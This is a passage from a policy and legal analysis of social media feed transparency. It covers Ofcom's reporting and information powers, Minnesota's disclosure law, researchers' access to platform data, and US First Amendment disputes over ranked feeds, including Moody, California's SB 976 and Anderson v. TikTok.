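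Irandoost and Parry suggest that Ofcom consider requiring categorised services to report, for each type of complaint, the share they uphold and how long they take to reach a decision. If a platform upheld 5% of complaints about restricted pornography and 40% of complaints about restricted war footage, Ofcom would know which filter to investigate. The figures would cost companies little to produce and would give Ofcom a practical way to enforce section 22.

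## Kinds of algorithmic transparency and what each reveals

Irandoost and Parry ask for one kind of transparency, published statistics. Lawmakers also use "transparency" for at least five other duties: explaining a recommendation to the user who sees it, publishing how ranking works, answering a regulator's questions, submitting to an audit, and giving researchers data. A company could comply fully with one of these duties without showing outsiders what the others would reveal.

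The ranking example shows how much they differ. Post B outranked post A because the user was more likely to reply to it and the company counted a reply as ten likes.

| Duty | What an outsider could learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommendation | This user saw post B because they often reply to such posts | That the user was likelier to like post A |
| Publish how ranking works | A reply counts as much as ten likes | The predictions for posts A and B |
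| Publish statistics | How many people saw posts like B | Why the software favoured those posts |
| Answer a regulator | Only what the regulator publishes | The two scores, which the regulator could see |
| Submit to an audit | Whether the company described its ranking truthfully | Most of the auditor's evidence |
| Give researchers data | Whether people who see more posts like B rate their feeds worse | Any data the company or a vetting body withholds |

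A duty to offer a non-personalised feed gives users a choice of feed. A user who switches to a chronological feed will see the newer of the two posts first but won't learn why post B used to lead. Legislators often combine disclosure rules with rules that change the feed. In Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, the 2026 law on children's accounts, one section requires platforms to explain, from July 2027, how they estimate users' ages. Another bars feeds based on personal data from the accounts of under-16s, which changes the feed without requiring platforms to explain it.

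A second feed can still help researchers. Gauthier and colleagues could show how much news the algorithm on X left out because they could compare its feed with X's chronological one.

### Explaining a post to the person who sees it

In June 2026 Ofcom published *How to Promote Media Literacy*, a set of non-binding recommendations for platforms and broadcasters. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Media Literacy*, they include explaining how recommender systems work and offering prompts such as "why am I seeing this?"

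A typical prompt on post B might read "because you often reply to posts about politics". That would be true but would omit the company's decision to count a reply as ten likes. A fuller prompt, which few companies would show voluntarily, would add that the user was two and a half times as likely to like a post further down as to like post B.

Prompts also appear only on posts that the user sees, so if a post is not shown to a user who would have liked it, neither that user nor the post's author gets an explanation. Prompts help users adjust their own feeds but are of little use for judging the whole system.

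### What X's code explains

X has published a lot of code, so it is a good test of whether publishing code makes a feed transparent. Its 2025 release left out the working weights. An outsider with only that release could work out that post B ranks above post A if a reply counts for more than 4.8 likes, and below it if a reply counts for less, but could not tell which was the case.

Under the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply counts as much as ten likes. But using the weights requires the four predictions, which come from a trained model that X keeps private. An outsider can tell what X values from the formula and the weights, but would also need the model and a particular user's history to predict which post that user will see first. X could hardly publish people's histories.

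An outsider with all of this could work out that Post A would lead in this example if X cut the reply weight to 4, but not whether users would then see fewer posts they disliked, or leave. That depends on how millions of people react, which X can find out by running experiments that outsiders mostly can't.

Published code reveals very little without the weights, and even with them it shows the company's priorities but few of its results. The priorities are still worth knowing. For example, people could argue about X's 2023 boost for paying subscribers because it was in the code. However, only an audit or a regulator's inspection could confirm that X runs the code it published.

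### Minnesota's section 325M.33

Minnesota's disclosure law requires platforms to explain how quality enters the ranking and to report the results of experiments, neither of which X's releases include. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has sued to block the law. The table lists the five main duties in the Minnesota Legislature's text, with an invented example of what a platform might post to comply. The example uses the same weights as before, plus the quality term from the discussion of HF 4400.

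| Duty | What a platform might publish |
|---|---|
| Limits on account activity | "You can reply 100 times an hour, 1,000 times a day, 5,000 a week and 15,000 a month. After 50 replies in a day, your further replies rank lower." |
| Quality and expressed preferences | "We survey two groups of users on whether posts are high quality, predict their answers for other posts, and use the lower rating. It has a weight of 0.6, against 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. We remove topics you have asked not to see." |
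| Activity at eight percentiles | Replies per month: 0, 0, 0, 2, 12, 40, 250 and 3,000 |
| Notifications | "Direct messages and security alerts are time-sensitive", followed by figures for each percentile, by day and by hour of the night |
| Experiments on 1,000 or more users | "For four weeks we cut the reply weight from 10 to 4 for 50,000 users. Posts that users rated low quality fell from 9% of their views to 7%. Views of posts that broke our rules, or that users had asked not to see, did not change." |

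The quality entry would show an outsider that the platform gives quality significant weight, since at 0.6 post A overtakes post B. But the section requires only an explanation of how the platform weights quality "in relation to other signals", and a company might argue that "quality matters less than replies" is enough. A company that doesn't assess quality could also say so, which would be embarrassing but probably more informative than a page of vague assurances.

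The percentiles, which run from the 10th to the 99.9th, show how far a few accounts dominate a platform. If the platform in the example has a million accounts, the top 0.1% is 1,000 accounts with at least 3,000 replies each, or at least 3 million in total. The bottom three quarters is 750,000 accounts with at most two replies each, or at most 1.5 million in total. The top 1,000 accounts therefore write at least twice as many replies as the bottom 750,000. A legislator would want to know this because the ranking model learns from replies.

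The section's drafting lets companies obscure this information. It sets no period for the activity figures, so a platform could report replies per day, and nearly every percentile would be zero. It also counts all account holders, so millions of dormant accounts would have the same effect. The notification duty is far more precise. It requires 144 figures, covering two kinds of notification at eight percentiles, for the whole day and for each of the eight hours from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.

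The experiments are the most valuable part, because they show how a change in the ranking affected people. SF 4380's holdout would have revealed only the combined effect of a year's changes, while section 325M.33 covers each experiment separately. The invented entry above, for example, shows that giving replies less weight reduced low-quality viewing by two percentage points, which an outsider could not learn from the code.

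The duty is both too broad and too narrow. It covers "all product experiments", with no start date and no exception for trivial ones, so testing a button's colour on 1,000 people seems to count. Yet companies have to report results only for three kinds of content: posts that users call high or low quality, posts that match or conflict with users' expressed preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. They don't have to report an experiment's effect on time spent or user satisfaction, and a company that never asks users about quality has no quality results to publish.

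The section doesn't say how often companies must update the page, and it doesn't provide for an auditor to check it. X changes its weights so often that a page updated once a year would soon be wrong.

### The federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed three bills on the subject, none of which is law. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act mainly concerns researchers' access to platform data. The 2023 version, introduced by Senator Chris Coons and others, would have had the National Science Foundation review research projects, required platforms to supply data to the approved ones, and had the Federal Trade Commission oversee privacy safeguards. It would also have protected researchers who collect public posts themselves. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended.

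The Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act would make platforms tell users when a feed relies on their personal data and let them switch to one that doesn't. The bill mostly provides choice rather than transparency, since users would not learn from the notice how the platform ranked one post against another.

The TERMS Act would make platforms publish their rules, warn users before closing their accounts, and report on how they enforce the rules. Users would learn more than they do now when a platform closes their account, but probably not when it only ranks their post low.

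Only the first of the three kinds of transparency would let outsiders check what a company says about its own feed. It is also the most expensive and the hardest to reconcile with privacy.

### Britain's register and transparency notices

Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists 39 services. Eleven are in Category 1, including TikTok, YouTube, X, WhatsApp and Roblox. A service enters Category 1 if it has a recommender system and more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also share each other's posts. Category 2A covers large search services, such as Google Search, and Category 2B covers large services with private messaging, such as Mumsnet, a forum for parents. Wikipedia, whose owner challenged the categories in court, is on a separate watch list and has no extra duties for now.

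Each categorised service must publish a report every year, and Ofcom sends the company a notice setting out the information, format and deadlines it requires. Ofcom first issues the notice as a draft, and Deloitte's *Online Safety Act Transparency* warns companies that this is their only chance to object that a figure is impossible to produce or commercially sensitive. Deloitte expects some questions to recur each year and others to follow a theme. Ofcom's *Transparency* (2026), published in April, asked civil society groups and the public what they wanted to see.

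The first reports are due by summer 2027, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. From 2028 Ofcom will publish an annual comparison of them. In the meantime, Category 1 and 2A services must publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the level of risk for each kind of illegal or harmful content.

The main limit on Ofcom's reporting powers is the subjects they cover. The *Online Safety Act 2023* lists what Ofcom may ask about, and the entry on algorithms covers how they promote or restrict illegal content, content harmful to children and a few related categories. If post B were a video of a dangerous stunt, Ofcom could make the company publish how its algorithm kept the video out of children's feeds. But the entry wouldn't apply if posts A and B were ordinary posts about tax. British reports will therefore probably contain a lot about harm and very little about quality, roughly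 the reverse of disclosures under Minnesota's law.

### What Ofcom can demand in private

Ofcom can obtain far more information than it can make companies publish. Under Part 7 of the Act, it can require any information it needs for its online safety work, provided the demand is proportionate. It can also make a company create new information, and can watch an algorithm working in real time.

Suppose Ofcom suspects that a video app is showing 14-year-olds posts that promote eating disorders. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* describes roughly how it would check:

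1. It drafts a notice, discusses the test with the company, and then issues the final version.
2. It supplies a set of test posts or tells the company how to assemble one, for example from accounts of a given age.
3. The company's own staff run the test, usually on a separate server so that real users notice nothing.
4. Ofcom can watch by screen-sharing if it has given at least seven days' notice. It cannot touch the system.
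5. The company sends the results, normally as totals and averages without personal data.

The company has time to prepare and its own staff run the test, so a dishonest company might try to show Ofcom a system altered to look better. Criminal law is the main deterrent. A company commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives false information. Ofcom can also require it to name a senior manager, who commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence.

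When Ofcom lacks the expertise, or doubts the company's answers, it can commission a report from an outside specialist, whom the Act calls a skilled person. Ofcom can appoint the specialist or have the company appoint one it has approved. Either way, the company pays and must give the specialist reasonable help. Ofcom may order a report when it is investigating a possible breach or thinks the company may be at risk of failing to comply, and says it will usually keep this power for serious or complex cases. It also has a formal audit power, which can include entering business premises. Under that power, its staff can view tests only on equipment in the UK, whereas remote viewing works for companies with no UK office.

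A company that pays its own auditor can influence the result. Ofcom's insistence on independent auditors solves part of that problem and would be worth copying in any American bill that relies on audits.

The fullest explanation available of one person's feed comes after a child's death, when Ofcom can, at a coroner's request, require a platform to disclose what the child saw, how the algorithm brought it to them, and whether they paused on it. Since December 2025, Ofcom's guidance has also covered notices that stop companies deleting such data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*.

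Ofcom could in principle examine the scores of posts A and B in this way, but it would need an online safety reason, and two posts about tax would hardly provide one. The public would learn only what Ofcom later chose to publish.

### Researchers' access to data

Researchers can ask questions that a regulator has no reason to ask, such as whether posts that one group loves and another hates make people like a platform less. They currently depend on the data companies choose to share. *Social Platforms Data Access*, a June 2026 report from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, says that Ofcom's powers were not designed to give independent researchers systematic access.

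Parliament has given ministers the power to change this through section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Information for research about online safety matters*, which adds section 154A to the Online Safety Act. Section 125 has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but it imposes no duty on platforms until ministers write regulations, consult on them and get both Houses to approve them. On 30 March 2026 the government told the Lords that it had not yet published a consultation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

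In July 2025, Ofcom set out options for giving researchers better access to platform data. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary, the government could clarify what existing law already allows, require platforms to run access schemes overseen by a regulator, or give a trusted intermediary the power to manage access. MLex's *Platforms to provide researchers with better access to data under UK proposal* (2025) lists three versions of the intermediary option, in which the intermediary passes on applications while platforms keep the data, vets requests itself, or holds the data in its own repository. Ofcom thought no single model would meet every need.

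The European Union is ahead, as vetted researchers there have been able to request data from the largest platforms and search engines since 29 October 2025 to study risks such as harm to minors, the law firm RPC explains in *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). The industry-funded Disruptive Competition Project calls putting the EU's rules into practice "fraught", and objects in *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act* that "online safety matters" could cover a very wide range of data. The second complaint seems fair, and ministers could answer it by listing in the regulations the kinds of data covered. But a narrow list would make the scheme less useful, because much of the value of research comes from questions that officials haven't thought of.

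### Trade secrets, gaming, privacy and cost

Companies often say that disclosure would let rivals take their business. X has published its ranking weights but kept the trained model and users' histories, which a rival would need most. X is only one company, and its owner had his own reasons for publishing, so TikTok might have more to lose. Experiment results are more sensitive than weights because they show competitors which ideas worked, so competitors don't have to run the tests themselves. Section 325M.33 contains no exception for trade secrets. Delaying publication by a year would remove most of the commercial harm and leave the results almost as useful to legislators.

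Publishing the weights can help people game the ranking. In the example, if the author of post A learns that a reply counts as ten likes, they can add "Do you agree?" at the end. If that raises the chance of a reply from 0.5% to 2%, post A's score goes from 0.25 to 0.40 and it overtakes post B, though it is no better than before. But people who post for a living already know that replies help, so secrecy mostly protects their advantage. There is a stronger case for secrecy with spam filters, because a spammer who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it, and hardly any honest user gains from knowing it. A law could require companies to describe these filters but let them keep the thresholds secret.

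Privacy is a major concern when researchers get access to user data, though a minor one when platforms publish only totals. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consultancy. This is the best argument for a repository where researchers analyse data without taking copies away. The regulator's own access also raises concerns, because the Act lets Ofcom demand information about a named individual's use of a service. Ofcom says it will limit personal data to what it needs. That safeguard deserves more attention from people who worry about officials knowing what the public reads.

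The cost of complying with a transparency rule depends mostly on the rule's design. Computers can produce Minnesota's 144 notification figures automatically, but writing up every experiment would be a serious burden for a large platform that runs thousands a year. Limiting the duty to experiments that change ranking would cut most of that work and lose little useful information. In Britain, Ofcom will not accept a report written for EU regulators in place of its own, so companies will have to prepare overlapping reports. Ofcom takes a company's size and resources into account, which matters for Mumsnet because it is in the same category as services run by Apple, Google and Microsoft.

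## Is a ranked feed the platform's own speech?

Platforms' main defence against American laws on ranking is that the order of a feed is their own speech. The argument has three steps:

1. A company that selects and arranges other people's speech is itself speaking.
2. A platform that ranks posts is selecting and arranging other people's speech.
3. A law that dictates the ranking therefore restricts the platform's speech.

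Even if a court accepts that a ranked feed is the platform's own speech, the state can still try to justify the law under intermediate or strict scrutiny, as Congress did with the rule requiring cable companies to carry local stations. The platform is in a much weaker position if it loses this argument, because the court may then treat ranking like any other business practice.

### Parades and shopping malls

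The Supreme Court has long protected private parties' choices about whose speech to carry. *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* protected a newspaper's choice of what to print. In 1986 the Court held that California could not make a private utility include a consumer group's views in the billing envelopes it used to send out its own newsletter. In 1995 it let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston turn away a gay and lesbian group, although they admitted almost everyone else. The parade is probably the best comparison for a platform that carries nearly everything people post.

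A business that isn't expressing anything has no such right. The Court allowed California to make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, and allowed Congress to make law schools host military recruiters, because neither the mall owner nor the schools were expressing a message that the visitors would alter. The dispute over feeds is therefore mostly about the second step, whether ranking posts is more like organising a parade or running a mall.

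### What *Moody* decided

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing speech. Florida barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Texas barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Texas's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts that supported it.

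The Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law blocked, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's and held that moderating content is "not speech" at all. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, but neither appeals court had considered how they affected services such as direct messaging, Gmail or Uber.

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion also explained why the Fifth Circuit was wrong, and four other justices joined that part. When Facebook and YouTube use their written standards to decide what their main feeds show, and in what order, they make expressive choices. It doesn't matter that they carry most of what people submit, or that nobody thinks Facebook agrees with every post. Texas wanted to correct a mix of views that its politicians thought was biased against conservatives, and Kagan wrote that this aim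 would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

This makes quality laws harder to defend, because a legislator who wants feeds to favour better posts has much the same aim as Texas, though usually a less partisan one. Both want to correct a mix of posts they consider poor. Kagan left room for laws with other aims, such as the cable rule, which was meant to save local broadcasters. A state can make a similar argument for regulating feeds to protect children's sleep, but not for regulating them to get people to read better journalism.

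### The question the Court left open

Kagan said in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Facebook's standards disfavour hate speech whoever the user is. An algorithm that shows each person whatever they seem to want, without applying any such standard, might be treated differently.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately about which uses of algorithms the First Amendment might protect. She thought it would protect a company whose staff decide to remove posts that support some candidate and write software to find them, since the software only carries out a human choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

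Barrett was also unsure about a company that asks a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what counts as hateful. X's filters that rely on Grok's labels may come close to this. Foreign ownership could matter too, because a foreign company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights. Barrett advised platforms to challenge laws one function at a time, so that courts could examine how each feed works.

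### The states against TikTok

Judges soon had to apply the footnote. In October 2024, fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok under consumer protection laws, claiming, among other things, that its recommendations keep children using the app compulsively. TikTok replied that the First Amendment protects its recommendations. *TikTok After Moody*, a note by Zhao, a Harvard law student, counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss.

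Several judges relied on the footnote. The New York judge said the state was attacking "the editorial choices of the user", not TikTok's own. The North Carolina judge thought a reasonable person could see the feed as reflecting the user's choices rather than the creative expression of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Other judges avoided the issue by ruling that endless scrolling does harm regardless of what the videos show, or that the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

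These rulings establish less than they seem to, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the complaint is true. Illinois alleged that TikTok's software learns only from how people interact with videos and gives no weight to the videos themselves. TikTok can dispute that with evidence later.

Zhao proposes a test based on the allegation. If the software ranks videos without using any of their features, such as subject or length, then nobody at TikTok is expressing a preference about videos, and the First Amendment shouldn't protect the ranking.

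The test is simple but draws the line in the wrong place. Software might use a video's subject only to predict that a cat lover will watch it, which doesn't convey TikTok's opinion of cats. A company could also gain constitutional protection just by adding video length to the model's inputs. A better test is whether the company prefers some posts to others for any reason besides how the user is likely to react. That is closer to the footnote, which refers to "independent content standards".

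### California's consent rule

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed as one that selects or prioritises other users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. With consent, the default limit is an hour a day, which the parent can change. The rule covers only users the platform knows to be minors until 1 January 2027, when platforms must start checking ages.

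The definition has exceptions for search results, private messages and accounts the user has expressly asked to see. A 15-year-old on X whose parents haven't consented could still see posts A and B from the ranking example if she followed their authors, or if X ordered posts by date or overall popularity. But X could not use the fact that she often replies to posts like B as a reason to put B first.

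NetChoice sued on its members' behalf and mostly lost. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit blocked the Act's rule on hiding like counts but not its default privacy settings or its rule on feeds. The judges held that some personalised feeds may be expressive and others not, and that a court would need to examine each company's algorithm to tell, so a trade association couldn't make the claim on its members' behalf. They also found the Act's definition of covered sites content-neutral, as the Congressional Research Service notes, because it isn't limited to social media.

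Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then brought their own cases in November 2025, with evidence about how their feeds work. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the rule in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. His reasoning was roughly as follows.

Each company first removes or demotes posts that break its written standards. Its software then predicts how each user will react to the remaining posts and combines the predictions into a score, much as X's does. Davila held that a court can separate these two stages, and that SB 976 affects only the second.

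At the first stage, people at the company decide, for example, that nudity doesn't belong on the platform. That is a judgment about speech, with what Davila called a "moral valence". The companies said that at the second stage they were telling users something like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that software selects what "this" refers to. YouTube shows someone cat videos because of that person's interests, not its executives' opinion of cats. The feed is "merely a mirror" of those interests, so restricting it doesn't restrict a message.

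Meta's evidence made this easier for him. Meta said its message was that users' own interests and preferences "are reflected" on its services, which comes close to saying that the feed only reflects its users.

On 21 August Davila also refused to block the rule during the companies' appeal, finding they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit on 6 November (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, 2026). California can enforce the rule in the meantime. Davila said more evidence could change the result.

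### Does a prediction carry a message?

The mirror comparison is the weakest part of Davila's order. In the ranking example, cutting the weight of a reply puts post A ahead of post B. The user hasn't changed, so a mirror would show her the same thing both times. The post she sees first depends partly on a weight the company chose.

Davila's conclusion could hold without the mirror comparison. He accepted that people at the companies chose to maximise engagement, but held that this choice is not a message. The Supreme Court has warned that conduct doesn't become speech just because someone intends to express an idea by it. It is hard to say what idea a company expresses by counting a reply as ten likes, except that replies keep people on the app. But the Court also said in the Boston parade case that the First Amendment can protect a speaker whose message can't be put neatly into words.

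Jack Balkin, a law professor whose article Zhao discusses, argues that engagement-maximising algorithms are expressive because people programmed them to serve human goals. This reasoning seems too broad, since people also program lifts and thermostats to serve human goals. Zhao answers that a newest-first feed would also count as speech if its owner claimed to offer users what is relevant.

Stuart Benjamin, another law professor, makes the better argument that the Supreme Court treated cable operators as speakers even though they chose channels partly by guessing what customers wanted to watch. Zhao replies that a person choosing channels can't help judging their subject and quality, while software trained only on clicks makes no such judgment. That difference is real, but it shrinks as recommender systems get better at analysing what is in a video.

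In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) disputes the idea that speech needs moral weight. He asks why a company's view that content is bad should be protected when its view that content will interest someone is not. He has a point, because a newspaper that prints horoscopes because readers like them is making no moral judgment, and *Tornillo* surely protects its choice to print them. Davila could reply that an editor at least knows a horoscope is going in, whereas nobody at YouTube knows which video a given teenager will see next.

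The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported California, makes the best opposing case. EPIC (2026) describes the choice to maximise engagement as content-agnostic. In a brief that Davila quoted, it argued that the companies designed their software to evaluate users, not messages. This seems right about the engagement predictions, but they are only part of a feed.

Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, law professors whose *Harvard Law Review* comment Zhao cites, think the class of algorithms covered by the *Moody* footnote is "probably close to nil". Every large platform moderates, so its feed never responds solely to what users do. For instance, TikTok excludes videos that break its guidelines from the For You feed. Calvert adds that Kagan herself saw Facebook and YouTube as applying their standards in their main feeds.

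If Douek and Lakier are right, courts can either treat every real feed as expressive, which leaves the footnote covering almost nothing, or divide a feed into parts, as Davila did, and ask which part a law regulates. Davila rejected the idea that a single moderation decision makes the whole feed expressive.

Separating moderation from prediction in a feed makes more sense for SB 976 than for many other laws. SB 976 restricts only the use of information about the user, so Facebook can still demote hate speech in a teenager's feed as much as it likes. This is true even though a company may demote a post by lowering the same score that its predictions produce.

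The platforms' best remaining argument relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records to target their sales pitches. The platforms say that California is likewise stopping them from using information to choose what to say. Davila distinguished the case because a sales pitch is plainly speech and a personalised feed isn't. If the Ninth Circuit rejects that finding, *Sorrell* will probably become the platforms' strongest precedent.

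### Four feeds compared

The table applies these arguments to four ways of ranking posts A and B. In the third row, a language model gives post B a 20% chance of being hostile and post A a 0% chance, and the company subtracts that probability from each post's score. The fourth row uses the quality term from the discussion of HF 4400, with a weight of 0.6.

| Feed | Which post leads | Is the order the company's speech? |
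|---|---|---|
| Newest first | The newer one | Probably not |
| Predicted engagement only | B, by 0.38 to 0.25 | Disputed; Davila says no |
| Engagement minus a hostility penalty | A, by 0.25 to 0.18 | The penalty is; the rest is disputed |
| Formula set by a quality law | A, by 0.58 to 0.53 | No, the state chose it |

In a *Moody* opinion that two other justices joined, Justice Samuel Alito gave newest-first ordering as an example of arranging speech without expressing anything. A law requiring that order could still restrict speech, because a platform such as Facebook could no longer demote hate speech, a choice *Moody* protects. A law that only gave users the option of a newest-first feed, and let the company keep removing what it dislikes, would be much safer from a First Amendment challenge.

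No large platform ranks its feed by predicted engagement alone. Such a feed is closest to the one described in Illinois's complaint, and the state judges were right to let that case go forward on those facts.

A company might rank posts by predicted engagement minus a penalty for hostility. The penalty reflects the company's decision that hostile posts deserve less attention, so a law against it would fail for the same reason as Texas's law. A law like SB 976 would stop the company from predicting how a particular teenager will react, but the company could still subtract the penalty from a post's overall popularity. If the company had simply told a language model to find "hostile" posts without defining the word, the penalty would be harder to defend as human judgment, and Barrett's question, which is still unanswered, would matter.

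If a quality law sets the ranking formula, the resulting order isn't the company's speech, and the company would object for that reason. Suppose the formula promotes posts that both groups of users like, and both like post A, which mocks refugees and which the company's own standards would demote. Without an exception for those standards, the law would make the company promote a post it objects to, as Florida's right-of-reply law did to the *Miami Herald*. Legislators could avoid this particular problem by letting the company apply its own standards first and the formula only to the remaining posts.

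Even then, the law would have to overcome Kagan's objection to governments improving the mix of speech. Davila's reasoning might help. If an engagement formula expresses nothing, a state that replaces it with another formula based on users' reactions doesn't change any message of the company's. SF 4380, the Minnesota bill on long-term value, fits this description better than HF 4400, because under it platforms would still predict what each user wants. YouTube told Davila that it already optimises for long-term satisfaction, and he held that this wasn't a message either. The same reasoning wouldn't protect a statutory list of good news sites, which doesn't depend on users' reactions.

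So a platform's free-speech protection grows with the number of judgments it makes about content. This gives a company worried about regulation a reason to adopt more written standards. That might be good for users, but some companies would write standards mainly for their lawyers to cite.

Other critics think courts already protect platforms too much. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that once courts treat ranking as editorial judgment, they will presume nearly every mandate about it unconstitutional. Mei thinks this is a mistake because it turns a freedom meant to serve democracy into a general barrier to governing. This prediction looks too pessimistic after Davila's order, though the Ninth Circuit could still prove it right.

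### The teenagers' own rights

Restricting a feed can raise First Amendment concerns even if the feed isn't the platform's own speech, because people also have a right to receive what others say. The Supreme Court has held that minors have a significant share of this right, and Calvert objects that California is making it harder for teenagers to find lawful posts they want to see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes the same argument in a Ninth Circuit brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey (2026) writes in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the law frustrates young people's ability to use the internet to its full potential.

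Davila answered that the main issue was still whether the platforms were expressing anything, and that in any case minors can search for whatever they want.

His first answer misses the point because a teenager's video about her band is speech whether or not TikTok is speaking when it recommends the video. Another teenager's interest in seeing it therefore doesn't depend on TikTok's rights.

The second is better but incomplete. People in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos to TikTok in 2025, by the company's count. Watching one second of each would take over 220 years. Search works for people who know what they are looking for, but part of a feed's value is showing them things they don't know about. A gay teenager in a small town may not know what to search for, or may not want to type it.

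Still, the burden is moderate, because teenagers can follow accounts, see popular posts and ask their parents for permission, though asking is not much help to a gay teenager with hostile parents. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that SB 976 burdens minors' right to receive speech, it would probably treat the rule as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. California would then have to show that personalisation itself harms minors and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to. Davila didn't consider that evidence because he found that no protected expression was at stake.

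### Who is liable for a recommendation?

The claim that ranking is speech also carries a risk for platforms, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own speech.

In 2021 Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after TikTok's For You feed showed her a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued, and in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the Third Circuit reasoned that because *Moody* held that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed, TikTok's recommendation was its own speech and Section 230 did not cover it. The court suggested that the case might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

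The Third Circuit thought the *Moody* footnote didn't apply because TikTok's algorithm also used data such as the user's age. Davila, also considering TikTok, treated demographic data as more information about the user for the feed to reflect. The two courts therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether TikTok's feed is its own speech. If it is, the company has a strong case against SB 976 and a weak one against Nylah's mother, and if it isn't, the reverse is true.

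A platform can try to avoid this choice by arguing that the arrangement is its own speech but each video is still the speech of whoever made it. Nylah's mother sued over harm done by a video that TikTok did not make. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit took a similar view of Section 230 in a case about Facebook, holding that the statute covers arranging other people's posts because that is part of what publishers do. This seems the better reading of the text. But it would leave companies protected from both regulators and most people their recommendations hurt, so judges' hesitation is understandable.

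*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, starts from the opposite assumption, that a platform with less protection under Section 230 should get more under the First Amendment. It notes that Davila's order calls this trade-off into question. Companies could lose both protections if courts decide that a lawsuit is about product design. In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge denied Meta and Google a new trial after a jury found them liable. The judge rejected their Section 230 defence because the verdict concerned design features, not content.

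Federal courts in California have not yet settled whether a ranked feed is the platform's own speech. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by Meta, holding that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). About 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction can therefore go ahead without a ruling on whether Section 230 covers the companies' feeds (Stanciuc 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

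The same appeals court will decide whether SB 976 restricts the companies' speech. If Meta persuades the court that a personalised feed is Meta's own expression, the plaintiffs in those 2,400 cases can cite the ruling alongside *Anderson* to argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

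## Is forced disclosure compelled speech?

A transparency law can leave a feed unchanged, but it makes the company say something, and American courts are also wary of compelled speech. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. In 1977 it held that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plates. Yet food companies have to list ingredients and banks have to state interest rates, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. Courts mostly use the Zauderer test to distinguish acceptable disclosure rules from unconstitutional compelled speech.

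### The four parts of the test

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised in newspapers that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they could still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court sided with Ohio on this point, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts from customers and that a duty to add facts restricts speech less than a ban.

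The Congressional Research Service sets out the conditions that courts have drawn from the case:

1. The speech is commercial, meaning that it proposes a transaction or concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and the audience.
2. The required statement is purely factual, so it must be literally true and not misleading.
3. The statement is uncontroversial.
4. The duty is reasonably related to a sufficient state interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

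If the speech isn't commercial, courts normally apply strict scrutiny and usually strike the law down. If it is commercial but the required statement is an opinion or disputed, courts tend to apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts uphold a law that meets all four conditions.

Much of what platforms would have to disclose lies somewhere between a price, which is commercial speech, and a company's view of immigration, which isn't. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* quotes at length, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat information as commercial speech just because customers might care about it. Its example was a law making a platform reveal its managers' political affiliations,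 which would interest some users but wouldn't be commercial speech.

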